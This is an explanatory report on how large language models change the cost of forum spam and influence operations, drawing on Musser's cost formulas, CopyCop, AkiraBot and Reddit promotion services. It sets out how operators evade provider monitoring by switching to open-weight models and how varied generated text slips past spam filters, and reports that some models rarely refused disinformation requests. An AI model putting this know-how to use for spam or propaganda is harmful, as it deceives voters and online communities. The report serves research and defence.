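# How large language models change the cost of forum spam and influence operations, and the evidence so far

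## How spam and influence campaigns worked before language models

Forum spam is unwanted promotional material that people post on discussion sites, usually in bulk. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change the opinions of a target audience. The two have different aims, and different people usually run them, but both need text, accounts to post it from, and readers. Since about 2022, large language models, programs that write new text on request, have made the text much cheaper. The effect on a campaign's total cost depends on how much the text cost before and how much everything else costs.

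### Basic terms

Much forum spam is plain advertising. The poster may own the product, or may be an affiliate who earns a commission when a visitor follows the poster's link to someone else's shop and buys something. Other forum spam targets search engines. A search engine ranks a page partly by how many other pages link to it, so a link on a forum can raise the spammer's site in the results even if nobody clicks on it. *The Nuts and Bolts of a Forum Spam Automator* (Shin, Gupta and Myers, 2011) notes that forums also attract spammers because defenders cannot simply blacklist or take down a forum with useful content.

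Astroturfing means making paid or coordinated messages look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. Sellers do this with product reviews and governments with political comments. The accounts that post these messages usually have a persona, an invented identity with a name, a biography, interests and a manner of writing. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts aimed at American voters, used personas that included Black Americans and conservative activists. Astroturfing of this kind is one technique used in influence operations. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines these operations by their deception alone, so the message may be true, and the operator may be a foreign state, a domestic politician or a private firm.

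A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on an enormous body of text. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The finished model can then write new text in response to an instruction, called a prompt, such as a request for a product review or ten differently worded comments on the same news story. Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it a little further on examples of one kind of writing, which costs far less than building a model from nothing.

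A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor use and ban users. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers, where its maker cannot see what they do with it. According to Goldstein and colleagues, the most capable models in September 2022 were still either private or hosted, so an operator who wanted to escape a provider's scrutiny had to use a weaker one.

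### The steps of a campaign

Every campaign, commercial or political, has to choose a target, write text, obtain accounts, post, get the posts seen and survive removal. Before 2022, software already did several of these jobs, and low-paid workers did most of the others.

Spammers automated the choice of target early. Willison's *Bulletin board spam* described TrafficBBS in August 2002 as a company that offered bulk submission to more than 120,000 web bulletin boards, including many simple ones that let anyone post without logging in. By 2011 spammers could buy XRumer, one of the most popular posting programs, which came with a companion tool that searched the web for forums matching a list of keywords. Matching helped because filters were less likely to catch a message on the forum's own subject. Propagandists choose an audience first and then a site, and they need more than a keyword search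 to learn enough about that audience to pass as part of it.

Spammers had a very cheap way to produce text and a moderately cheap one. The very cheap way was to write one message as a template, with alternatives for some of the words, and let software pick a different combination for each post. A variant, called spinning, started from an existing article, often someone else's, and swapped in synonyms. *DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) reverse-engineered The Best Spinner, reputedly the leading tool, which sold for $77 a year and used a dictionary of about 750,000 synonyms. It might replace "home" with "house", "residence" or "household". The result only had to differ enough from the original that a search engine would not recognise it as a duplicate, even if it read badly. One advertiser offered to spin and post 500 articles for $5, or a cent each, while people who spun articles by hand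 earned perhaps $2 to $8 an hour. In the paper's sample of pages from wikis that spammers had heavily abused, 52% of the English content pages were machine-spun.

Hiring a writer was moderately cheap. *Dirty Jobs* (Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) examined seven years of job postings from Freelancer.com, where workers around the world bid on tasks. The researchers read a random sample of 2,000 postings and judged 29.2% of them to be abusive in some way. By far the largest abusive class, at nearly one posting in ten, was writing articles and blog posts to influence search engines. When the researchers advertised jobs of their own, the bids came to about $3.00 for a 500-word article, roughly 300 times the spinner's one cent. The comparison is rough because the prices come from different advertisements and different years, but it shows that spammers had to pay dollars for readable text,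 while the nearly free text read like nonsense.

Propagandists could make less use of nonsense text than spammers could, because a persona has to sound like a member of the community it claims to belong to. Investigators have exposed operations through a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error. The obvious solution was to hire people to write the posts. Observers long suspected the Chinese government of hiring as many as two million people to post comments under false identities, and nicknamed them the "50-cent party" after their supposed pay per comment. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) estimated that they wrote about 448 million comments a year. It also found that they mostly avoided arguing with critics, and instead changed the subject and cheered for China, the Communist Party and its revolutionary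 history.

Operators who lacked such a workforce took shortcuts that exposed them. Networks of automated accounts posted the same text repeatedly, which made them easy to find. Long articles were even harder to supply. Goldstein and colleagues recount the case of Inside Syria Media Center, a news site that Russian military intelligence ran as a front. Its invented journalists began to plagiarise one another, and an editor at a publication that had received one of their articles asked about it. The odd reply led the editor to investigate the site. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were writing for. That operation also failed once the freelancers looked into their employer.

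Accounts were a smaller obstacle for spammers. The XRumer software automatically filled in registration forms, confirmed activation emails and attempted CAPTCHAs. Paid human solvers handled the harder CAPTCHAs for about $1 per thousand. Freelancers also sold ready-made accounts, many for a few cents each. The software then logged in, looked for a discussion that matched the spammer's keywords, posted, and reported its success rate on each kind of site. In an experiment by Motoyama and colleagues, people who placed forum links for a fee bid about $0.50 per link, fifty times the price of a spun article with automatic posting.

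A market also developed for making posts more visible. *Characterizing Key Stakeholders in an Online Black-Hat Marketplace* (2015) describes SEOClerks, a site where sellers offered links, followers, retweets and likes, nearly all of them fraudulent, at prices from $1. Between 2014 and 2016, political operators used automated accounts to push topics into Twitter's trending list, until Twitter changed how it computed the list. Operators who used longer articles often wanted a reputable outlet to repeat the claim, which researchers call narrative laundering.

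Finally, spammers and propagandists had to keep their posts and accounts from being removed. Posting software varied its wording and its traffic to make patterns harder to spot, and it could give an account a history of harmless posts before the advertising began. The threat of removal also affected propagandists' strategy. Meta and Twitter took down well over a hundred influence operations after 2016, and some well-resourced states responded by investing in fewer, more detailed personas. Goldstein and colleagues note that other states may have decided a persona wasn't worth building if a platform was going to delete it, and settled for distraction, where the quality of each message matters much less.

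### When spam pays

A spammer makes money as long as

messages delivered × response rate × revenue per response > total cost.

The rule comes from direct marketing. A paper mailing in the United States cost between $250 and $1,000 per thousand letters, and about 2.15% of recipients responded, so at the lower price each response cost the sender roughly $12. Email lowered the cost of sending. Retail spam services charged a little under $80 per million messages, so a campaign could cover its costs with a response rate thousands of times lower.

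Evidence of how rarely spam led to a purchase was anecdotal until *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured it. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of infected home and office computers that its operators used to send spam, and altered some of the messages so that the links led to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy let visitors fill a shopping cart but returned an error when they tried to check out. Over 26 days the researchers followed about 347.6 million pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, which is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages sent, or about one for every three million accepted.

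The 28 shopping carts totaled $2,731.88. Pharmacy affiliate programs paid commissions of 40–50%, so an affiliate would have kept less than $1,400, while sending the messages at retail prices would have cost more than $25,000. Kanich and colleagues calculated that buying delivery would make sense only if it were 20 times cheaper. To explain why the spam continued anyway, they suggested that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid a few programmers instead of a price per message. The researchers had handled only about 1.5% of the network's traffic, so the whole campaign might have brought in about $3.5 million a year in sales.

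These numbers rest on 28 people who might not have completed their purchases, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying the rate to other settings. Forum spam works differently, since one post can have many readers or none, and a link placed for search engines doesn't depend on the post's readers to make money. The structure of the calculation still applies. Storm's machines generated every message from a template, so the writing already cost next to nothing per message and a language model could have saved its owners very little. Better text could have helped them only by getting more messages past the filters or by persuading more readers. Cheaper writing would have directly lowered the total cost for a spammer who paid $3.00 an article.

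### When propaganda pays

Propagandists have no sales figures to show whether their spending worked. Sometimes the effect is clear. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and people came who would otherwise have stayed at home. But operators can usually count only clicks and shares, which are poor measures of whether anyone changed their mind, and opinions shift for many reasons at once. Historians have found that intelligence agencies exploited this uncertainty to exaggerate the results of their own operations for bureaucratic gain.

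If spammers keep paying for a tool year after year, it probably earns them money, because those who lose money eventually stop. Continued use by a government office, or by a contractor whose client cannot check results, is much weaker evidence that a tool works. Such an operator may adopt language models because they work, or because it can then report ten times as many posts for the same budget.

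### The 2023 forecast

The report by Goldstein and colleagues, published in January 2023, is the fullest statement of what researchers expected language models to do to influence operations. It grew out of a workshop of 30 specialists in October 2021 and a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Goldstein and colleagues made seven predictions by sorting the expected changes under three headings already common in the field: the actors who run a campaign, their behaviour, and the content they put out.

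On actors:

- Lower costs will draw in more propagandists, and a more varied group of them.
- Firms that sell influence for hire will become more important, with an advantage for those that automate their writing.

On behaviour:

- Campaigns will grow in scale.
- Expensive existing tactics will become cheaper, for instance trying out a message on one platform before spreading it on others.
- New tactics will appear, such as chatbots that work on a target one to one, in real time.

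On content:

- Messages will become more credible and persuasive, above all where the propagandist lacks the language or culture of the audience.
- Campaigns will become harder to discover, because the accounts will no longer repeat identical text.

There was already a little evidence for some of this. One researcher had fine-tuned a freely available model on posts from the forum 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there, which at least showed that one person could run such an operation. Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists, but much less confident about how. They wrote that many of the changes they described were only possibilities. They also listed the arrival of easy-to-use writing tools among the critical unknowns, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a free chatbot anyone could use, two months before their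 report came out.

They also pointed out that an operator with a model still needs a way to distribute the text and an audience it can persuade. A campaign may well grow in scale, as they predicted, without reaching more people, so counting posts is not enough to measure its reach. Measuring persuasion requires experiments with readers. The prediction about discovery is the hardest to test because the record includes only campaigns that somebody caught. A year with few known cases could mean that propagandists made little use of the models, or that they used them well enough to avoid detection.

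## What a post costs to write: human, machine and mixed

In the early 2020s, researchers disagreed about whether language models would save propagandists money, since a person still had to check the output and human writers were already paid little. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, tried to settle the question with a few formulas and the little that reporters had learned about pay in Russian operations. Musser, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also co-authored the 2023 forecast by Goldstein and colleagues.

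The formulas give the marginal cost of a post, the cost of producing one more once a campaign is running. Musser had short social media posts in mind, but the formulas also work for forum comments, product reviews or articles with different inputs. An operator can pay a person to write, let a model write unsupervised, or pay a person to check what a model writes.

### What a human writer costs

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L.

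Musser took the wages from three press reports. In 2014 and 2015 the Internet Research Agency advertised jobs at 40,000 rubles a month, or $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. The range is wide mainly because the ruble collapsed in late 2014 and partly because the length of the working month is uncertain. An article about the agency's 2014 budget implies $3.62 to $5.44 an hour. In 2022 a reporter from *Fontanka*, a St Petersburg publication, applied to Cyber Front Z, a group with apparent ties to the agency, and was offered the equivalent of $1.41 to $2.78 an hour.

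Two of the reports also give writing quotas for staff. Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. The agency's Twitter staff had a quota of five or six tweets an hour in 2014.

A post costs $0.06 at the lowest wage and highest speed, and $1.91 at the highest wage and lowest speed. Musser treated all wages and speeds within their ranges as equally likely, drew 10,000 random combinations (Monte Carlo sampling), and got an average of $0.44 per post. That is more than the $0.36 given by dividing the middle wage by the middle speed, because slow writers cost so much more per post.

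Other sources give this figure some support. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) uses a troll-farm wage of $660 a month for 100 comments a day, or $0.22 a comment if the staff worked every day. That is half of Musser's average but well within the range. Musser also notes that $0.44 is close to the supposed rate of China's "50-cent party", but this is weak evidence because most of those writers seem to have been salaried officials. All the inputs come from a few reports about Russia, and wages elsewhere could be very different.

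### What a person and a model cost together

The price of using a model depends on the number of tokens it reads and writes. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a short post has about 40. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.00006 per token for GPT-4, its best model at the time, so a post cost $0.0024 in computing. A competitor, Cohere, charged a quarter of that. Musser allowed for costs up to ten times OpenAI's price in case operators ran models on their own machines, and used a range of $0.0006 to $0.024 per post, with an average of about $0.01. Even at the top of this range, an unchecked post cost less than the cheapest human-written one.

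Musser thought that most operators would still want someone to check the posts, at least in campaigns where consistency and quality mattered. A checked post costs

(w/(αL) + IC) / p.

Here α (alpha) is how many times faster a worker can prompt a model and review its output than write a post from scratch. IC (inference cost) is the computing cost of one output. The usable rate, p, is the share of outputs that the operator can post, perhaps after a light edit. Dividing the whole sum by p accounts for the outputs that the operator pays for but the reviewer throws away.

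Suppose a worker earns $4 an hour and can write ten posts in that time, so a handwritten post costs $0.40. The same worker can review 50 language model outputs an hour, which makes the labour cost $0.08 per output. Computing adds $0.01. If three outputs in four are usable, each usable post costs $0.09 / 0.75 = $0.12, which is 70% less than a handwritten one. The reviewer's time accounts for almost 90% of the remaining cost.

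The model stops saving money when p falls to

1/α + IC × L/w,

which in the example is 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225. Computing is so cheap that the first term does nearly all the work. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing, slightly more than one output in five has to be usable.

That makes α the most important input, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Nobody had timed propagandists at this work, so Musser borrowed figures from studies of programmers who used AI to complete their code. In one study, programmers accepted 25% of the suggestions and became about 6% more efficient overall, which implies that α was about 4.3. Values from other studies ranged from a little over 2 to about 10, and Musser sampled from 2 to 10. It is doubtful how well these figures apply to propaganda, because someone can judge a one-line comment faster than a block of code but may first have to read the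 discussion it is meant to join.

The inputs also affect one another. A reviewer who spends longer on prompts and edits will find more of the outputs usable but get through fewer of them, so p rises as α falls. The value of p depends on the operator and the task as well as the model, and a model with a high p for tweets might have a low one for long articles.

### The 2023 results

Musser varied all the inputs over their ranges and found that a model would pay for itself, on average, once about 25% of its outputs were usable. The threshold was between 12% and 51% in 95% of the simulations, and nearly all of that spread came from uncertainty about α. A highly reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70%. If 75% of outputs were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over ten million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

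Ten million posts is a very large campaign. In the data on state-linked accounts that Twitter released from October 2018 to December 2021, only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had higher totals. Many of the Saudi posts were automated quotations from the Quran, which a language model couldn't have made cheaper. At the same saving per post, a campaign of 100,000 posts would save about $30,000.

The models of the time seem to have exceeded the 25% threshold easily. Musser cites an experiment by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 propaganda articles and only two missed the point they were meant to make. For *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), Williams, Chan and colleagues sent each of 13 models 2,200 requests for material such as false voting dates and invented accusations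 against British politicians. Only three models explicitly refused more than 10% of either kind of request. The researchers then asked people to tell some of the machine-written items from human ones, and text from nine of the 13 models was judged human more than half the time.

None of these measures is exactly p. A post can pass as human and still be useless to a campaign, and readers looking for machine-written text are stricter than most. But the results would have to be far off for the true usable rate to be below one in four.

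### When the provider can ban the operator

When the provider of a hosted model bans an operator, the operator can usually get access again, but it takes some work. Musser calls the cost of each detection P, and estimates it at between half an hour and two hours of a worker's pay, or $6.84 on average. If the provider has a chance λ (lambda) of catching the operator at each output, monitoring adds an average of

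Pλ/p

to the cost of a usable post. The division by p appears again because the provider can see the rejected outputs as well.

With P = $5, the $0.28 saving in the example disappears when λ reaches about 4%. At that rate, the provider catches the operator about once every 24 outputs, or once every 18 published posts. Musser's simulation also gave 4%, with a plausible range of 0.9% to 12%. Catching 1% of outputs would add less than seven cents to each post in the example, and catching 0.1% would add less than one cent.

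In a nontechnical summary for CSET, Musser uses a stricter standard, a 10% chance per output, which would eliminate the saving under nearly all of the assumptions. Musser concedes that a provider would find this standard extremely hard to meet.

These thresholds assume that an operator who gives up on the hosted model goes back to human writers, but the operator could switch to an open-weight model instead. Suppose the best open-weight model is 90% as good for the task, so that its usable rate is 0.675 when the hosted model's is 0.75. A post then costs $0.09 / 0.675 = $0.133, about $0.013 more than with the hosted model before monitoring. Monitoring can therefore add at most $0.013 a post to this operator's costs, because beyond that it is cheaper to switch. The provider reaches this limit by catching 0.2% of outputs, and catching more doesn't raise the operator's costs any further.

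Over ten million posts, the cap comes to about $133,000, while the operator still saves more than $2.6 million. Musser's own estimate for an open-weight model that is 90% as good is less than $250,000, provided both models are usable more than half the time. The paper's list of main results also gives $740,000 for an open-weight model that is usable 70% of the time when the other model is usable 75% of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's formulas, which give about $94,000 at average inputs, so the lower estimate is a better guide.

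Open-weight models can have fixed costs, which matter most to small campaigns. Musser considered an operator who spends $600 fine-tuning a model to match a hosted one. If the hosted model's provider catches 0.1% of outputs, the operator recovers the $600 after roughly 130,000 posts. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, would save money over the fine-tuned model only after about 410 million posts. King and colleagues' estimate for China, 448 million comments a year, is just above that number, but many separate offices wrote those comments, and none would have saved enough to justify training its own model.

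At least one large operation has used open-weight models. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied 2,646 French articles from CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites that spreads stories for a pro-Russian operation. They had seven models rewrite the articles, on the principle that a model makes fewer changes to text that resembles its own. The results supported an earlier claim that the operators had used Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models, and suggested that they had also used models from the French company Mistral.

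Other operators have stayed with hosted models even where the formulas favour a switch. By 2023 networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because someone had used it to generate posts and published the output unchecked. Musser took this as a sign that propagandists may choose the tool that is easiest to start using. Monitoring could deter such people more than the formulas predict, because they might not try another model after a ban.

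### The price in late 2026

The computing prices in Musser's paper are out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI listed its cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, half its predecessor's price or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At the expensive end, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40 when it came out in November, 20% less than the previous version (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

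The table applies these prices to a 40-token post. It also includes the cost of a 500-token prompt, which is enough for a persona and the comment the post replies to, whereas Musser counted only the output. The last column uses the same wage, speeds and usable rate as the worked example.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Computing cost of one output | Cost of a usable post with a reviewer |
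|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00007 | $0.107 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.0014 | $0.109 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.0056 | $0.114 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.0070 | $0.116 |

Top-end prices have changed little since 2023, when GPT-4's rate worked out at $60 per million tokens, compared with $50 for Astra's output now. Cheaper models are available, with Luna's output costing 120 times less than GPT-4's did, and OpenAI charges half the listed price for batch jobs. These savings make little difference to an operator who keeps a reviewer. The cost of a post in the example falls only from $0.12 to $0.107, because the reviewer still costs $0.08 per output.

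For the same reason, a better model can be worth paying for. Astra's computing cost is 100 times Luna's, but Astra would still be cheaper overall if it raised the usable rate from 75% to 82%, because the reviewer would waste less time. This no longer holds if the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A thousand extra output tokens would add $0.0005 to each attempt with Luna but $0.05 with Astra, which even a perfect usable rate couldn't offset.

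The usable rates from 2023 are probably out of date too, because newer models follow instructions more reliably. If 95% of Luna's outputs were usable, a reviewed post would cost $0.084. If the reviewer also worked twice as fast, checking 100 outputs an hour, the cost would fall to $0.042. Saving much more than that would require removing the reviewer.

### When nobody reviews the output

Without a reviewer, a post costs only the computing. With Luna that is $0.00007, about 1,500 times less than a reviewed post and nearly 6,000 times less than the handwritten one.

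The most striking published comparisons leave out the cost of human review. Williams and colleagues started from a Chinese content service that charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, or $4,500 a month for ten articles a day. They estimated that generating the same amount would cost $0.30 with Google's Gemini and $9 with Llama 3 on a rented machine. If someone earning $4 an hour spent five minutes checking each article, wages would add $100 a month. The total would still be far below $4,500, but with Gemini it would be hundreds of times the $0.30 computing cost.

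Timm and colleagues made a similar comparison for debates. In their experiment, a system built on a small OpenAI model argued with people over three rounds, at about $0.0045 per debate. They calculated that such a system would be 147 times more cost-effective than the staff of a state-run operation, again with nobody reading the messages before they went out.

Icard and colleagues searched CopyCop's articles for traces of the instructions given to the model. They found 81 articles that included an identity the model had been told to adopt, 42 with stray English in the French text, and 115 that contained comments on the writing task, such as a note that the original article did not mention President Macron. Together these make up 9% of the articles and appeared on 50 of the 84 sites. The counts are approximate because the researchers used another language model to find the errors. A reviewer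 who read the articles would have caught most of these errors, so the operators either had no reviewer or had one who paid little attention.

Musser's formulas have no term for the damage a bad post does, but it is easy to add one. Suppose each unusable post that gets published costs the operator d dollars, perhaps because a platform removes the account or a journalist exposes the site. A reviewer who catches every bad post is worth paying if

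(1 − p) × d > w/(αL).

If review costs $0.08 per post and 91% of posts are usable, roughly CopyCop's rate if those errors were its only failures, a reviewer saves money when a bad post costs more than about $0.89. It therefore makes sense for a spammer who would lose an account worth a few cents to post everything unread, but not for an operator who has spent months building a convincing persona. Musser made a similar exception for campaigns that only aim to distract, which could already be fully automated in 2023.

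A second model can also do some of the checking. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had small models write political messages in a persona's voice and evaluated them automatically. Checking each post with another call to Luna would roughly double the computing cost, to about $0.00014. The check would probably catch stray English or a leaked instruction, but perhaps not a subtler mistake about the community the persona claims to belong to.

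Monitoring by the provider has a much larger relative effect on cost when no human reviews the output. If each detection costs the operator $5 and the provider catches 0.1% of outputs, the expected penalty is $0.005 per output, about 70 times Luna's price for writing it. A fully automated operator therefore has a strong reason to use an open-weight model, even a noticeably worse one, if it can get the computing power to run it.

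### The computing power that past campaigns would need

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated how much computing power that would take. Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, broke several well-known campaigns into tasks, measured how much computing each task takes with small open-weight models on an Nvidia V100, and added up the results. The V100 is an older data-centre processor that US export rules do not restrict.

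Puri's example of propaganda was a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets over two weeks around the 2016 Brexit referendum. Puri simulated campaigns of 50,000 to 100,000 posts over 15 to 30 days, with 50 to 100 tokens per post. The largest and fastest of these needs ten million tokens in 15 days, or fewer than eight tokens a second. Ten V100 chips would exceed the upper estimate of the speed needed for every campaign in the paper, including voice-cloning fraud, where a model has to reply to a victim within seconds. Puri estimated that such a system would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay.

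Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for extra work such as researching targets or reasoning before each reply. All the estimates assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of this size can carry out the campaigns. If larger models are needed, the costs could be higher. Small models are improving quickly, though. Among more than 5,000 open-weight models on a public leaderboard, the size needed to reach a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Some developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so the gain in practical usefulness may be smaller.

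Limiting access to chips would do little to raise the cost of generating text. Puri calculated that the computing power used in one biomedical research project, which predicted the structures of 559 proteins, could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit tight enough to stop a campaign on the scale of the Brexit network would also stop a lot of ordinary research.

At the rates in the worked example, writing the network's 65,000 tweets would cost $26,000 with human writers, about $6,900 with Luna and a reviewer, and less than $5 with Luna alone. The 13,000 accounts would cost far more than $5, even at a few cents each.

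### What the cost of writing leaves out

Musser's formulas include the cost of writing the text but not the costs of accounts, distribution and management. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than writing the posts. The analysis assumes a propaganda outlet that already has its accounts and staff and is deciding whether to change how it writes. A newcomer would also have to pay for accounts and staff, so cheaper text would reduce its total costs by a smaller share.

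The Internet Research Agency's budget gives a rough idea of that share. The agency had an estimated $10 million in 2014 and set aside half of it to pay in cash, probably as salaries. If all of that cash had gone to writers, a 70% saving on writing would have cut the total budget by 35%, and free text would have cut it by 50%. The actual saving would have been smaller, since some of the staff must have done other jobs.

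The saving can be even smaller for spammers. One who already used spun text, at a cent an article, could save at most that cent, but the text would be better. At Luna's prices, a readable 500-word article costs about $0.0004 to generate, so a spammer can now get the kind of text that used to cost $3.00 for less than spun text costs. Musser's formulas treat every usable post as equally good, so they don't capture this improvement or the similar one for propagandists who write in a foreign language.

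Management could also reduce the savings, because someone still has to choose the targets and decide what the campaign should argue. Musser adds that an office whose standing depends on the size of its staff may not want to replace them. Private firms that sell influence have a stronger reason to adopt the models, because they keep whatever they save.

An operator might also spend the savings on more posts. Suppose a campaign spends $0.40 a post on writing and another $0.40 on accounts, distribution and management, about the same split as in the agency's budget. If using a model and a reviewer cuts the writing cost to $0.107 a post, the same budget buys 58% more posts. If the text were free, it would buy twice as many, and further growth would require cheaper accounts or distribution.

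## Commercial spam on websites and discussion forums

Language models can help spammers whose text was already nearly free by improving that text. The best-documented example is AkiraBot, a program that wrote a different sales message for every website it spammed. The security company SentinelOne published its report *AkiraBot* in April 2025, based on several copies of the program's code and logs, with files going back to September 2024.

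### How AkiraBot worked

AkiraBot sent its messages through the contact forms and customer-service chat boxes on small businesses' websites. It advertised a search engine optimisation (SEO) service, marketed as a way to raise the business's site in search results. Early versions targeted online shops built with Shopify, and later ones added sites built with other tools such as Wix and Squarespace.

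For each site, the program copied text from the pages and put it into a prompt with the site's name and a generic outline of a sales message. GPT-4o mini, a small hosted model from OpenAI, used the prompt to write a pitch that included a brief description of the business. The program then submitted the pitch through the site's form. It used paid services to get past CAPTCHAs, and proxies (intermediary computers) to make its traffic appear to come from many places.

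Spam filters commonly look for repeated text. Once the same sentence has been sent to a few hundred sites, a filter can block every later message that contains it. Templates with a few interchangeable words are only slightly harder to catch, because the surrounding words stay the same. A language model writes new sentences each time, so the filter has no shared wording to match.

SentinelOne inferred this advantage from the program's design and did not measure how many more messages got through. The messages still had something in common, because each had to direct the reader to the seller. The operator rotated the links among dozens of domains, and SentinelOne lists 34 of these domains as the easiest thing for a filter to block.

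Across all the log files, SentinelOne counted more than 420,000 distinct websites that the program had targeted. The files from January 2025 alone list more than 80,000 successes and about 11,000 failures, a success rate of about 88%, though the failures include some from earlier runs. A success means only that the program submitted its message. The site's owner may have deleted it unread, and the logs don't record sales.

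OpenAI disabled the key that gave the program access to the model, but only after SentinelOne reported it. Every version of the program used one of the same two keys, so OpenAI had apparently detected very few of its outputs before then. If OpenAI had detected even 0.1% of them and disabled the key each time, the operator would have needed a new key about 400 times over 420,000 messages.

### What AkiraBot needed to earn

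404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* calls the advertised service a scam and reports that it cost about $30 a month. SentinelOne does not report what the operator spent, so the estimate below assumes every price and quantity except the number of sites and domains.

| Item | Assumption | Cost for 420,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the model | 1,000 tokens in and 150 out per site, at $0.15 and $0.60 per million | $101 |
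| CAPTCHAs | One paid solution per site, at $2 per thousand | $840 |
| Proxies | 2 megabytes per site, at $4 per gigabyte | $3,360 |
| Servers | $100 a month for seven months | $700 |
| Domains | 34, at $10 each | $340 |
| Programming | 300 hours, at $20 an hour | $6,000 |
| Total | | $11,341 |

Suppose the average customer pays for three months before cancelling, and the seller spends nothing on the service itself. Each customer then brings in $90, so about 126 customers, or one for every 3,300 sites, would cover the whole bill. About 60 would cover the running costs, excluding the programmer's time.

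This response rate is far higher than that of Storm's pharmacy spam, but about 70 times lower than that of paper mailings. A message sent through a business's contact form is probably closer to a letter than to bulk email, since the owner expects real customers to write that way. The campaign could easily have made money, but outsiders can't tell without its sales figures.

Programming is the largest cost in the table, and proxies are the largest running cost. The text makes up less than 1% of the total. Some of the assumptions could be off several-fold, but the text would have to cost more than 30 times the estimate to match the proxies. If OpenAI had provided the text for free, the operator would have needed about one fewer customer.

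The model looks more valuable when compared with the alternatives. Human writers would have charged $168,000 for 420,000 tailored messages, at the $0.40 a post from the earlier example. A fixed template would have cost nothing but would have been easier to block. The operator got unique messages for about $100, which paid for itself if they brought in 1% more customers than a template would have.

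### Product promotion on Reddit

A contact form usually reaches one business, but a comment on a popular forum can reach thousands of people, who may keep finding it for years if search engines rank the page highly. Reddit is especially attractive to spammers for this reason. Many people add "reddit" to their Google searches because they trust its users more than they trust ordinary web pages. The site consists of many separate forums, called subreddits, which volunteers moderate. Readers vote posts up or down, and the votes an account receives add up to a public score called karma.

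In 2024 a service called ReplyGuy advertised itself as "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit". 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes how it worked. A customer entered a company's name and web address, and the service suggested keywords, found matching discussions and posted replies that mentioned the product. It posted from its own pool of accounts unless the customer connected their own. XRumer had already matched forums to keywords and posted automatically more than a decade earlier, and ReplyGuy added replies written to fit the conversation.

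ReplyGuy told customers on its website to think of a reply as an investment, because future internet users would keep finding it. The investment was riskier than this pitch implied, since Reddit had banned most of the accounts that the founder used as examples. ReplyGuy also promised that many replies would get "lots of upvotes", but that is an advertising claim, and 404 Media had no figures for ReplyGuy's customers or their sales.

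404 Media quotes a YouTube video in which a marketer recommends using bought accounts with a good reputation to post comments with affiliate links under Reddit threads that already rank well on Google. Marketers call this "parasite SEO" because the comment benefits from the ranking of someone else's page. The video is evidence that people were promoting the tactic, but it doesn't establish how many such comments existed, what they earned, or whether a person or a model wrote them.

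### Writing for AI search tools

By 2026 many marketers had begun trying to get AI search tools to repeat their claims. These tools, such as ChatGPT's search and Google's AI Overviews, look up web pages related to a question and write an answer that cites some of them. They often cite Reddit. It appeared in 5.5% of Google's AI Overviews, more than any other source, according to a report by the analytics company Ahrefs cited in Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). Reddit was also the site that four leading AI tools cited most in May 2026, according to data from Semrush, another analytics company, in The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?*

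The marketing industry calls this work generative engine optimisation (GEO) or answer engine optimisation (AEO). Unlike older forum spam, it does not need anyone to click a link. Some SEO specialists think a chatbot can pick up a brand from its name alone. That suits a company promoting its own product, which gains from any sale, but not an affiliate, whose commission depends on the link. Leaving out the link also removes one of the signs moderators used to look for.

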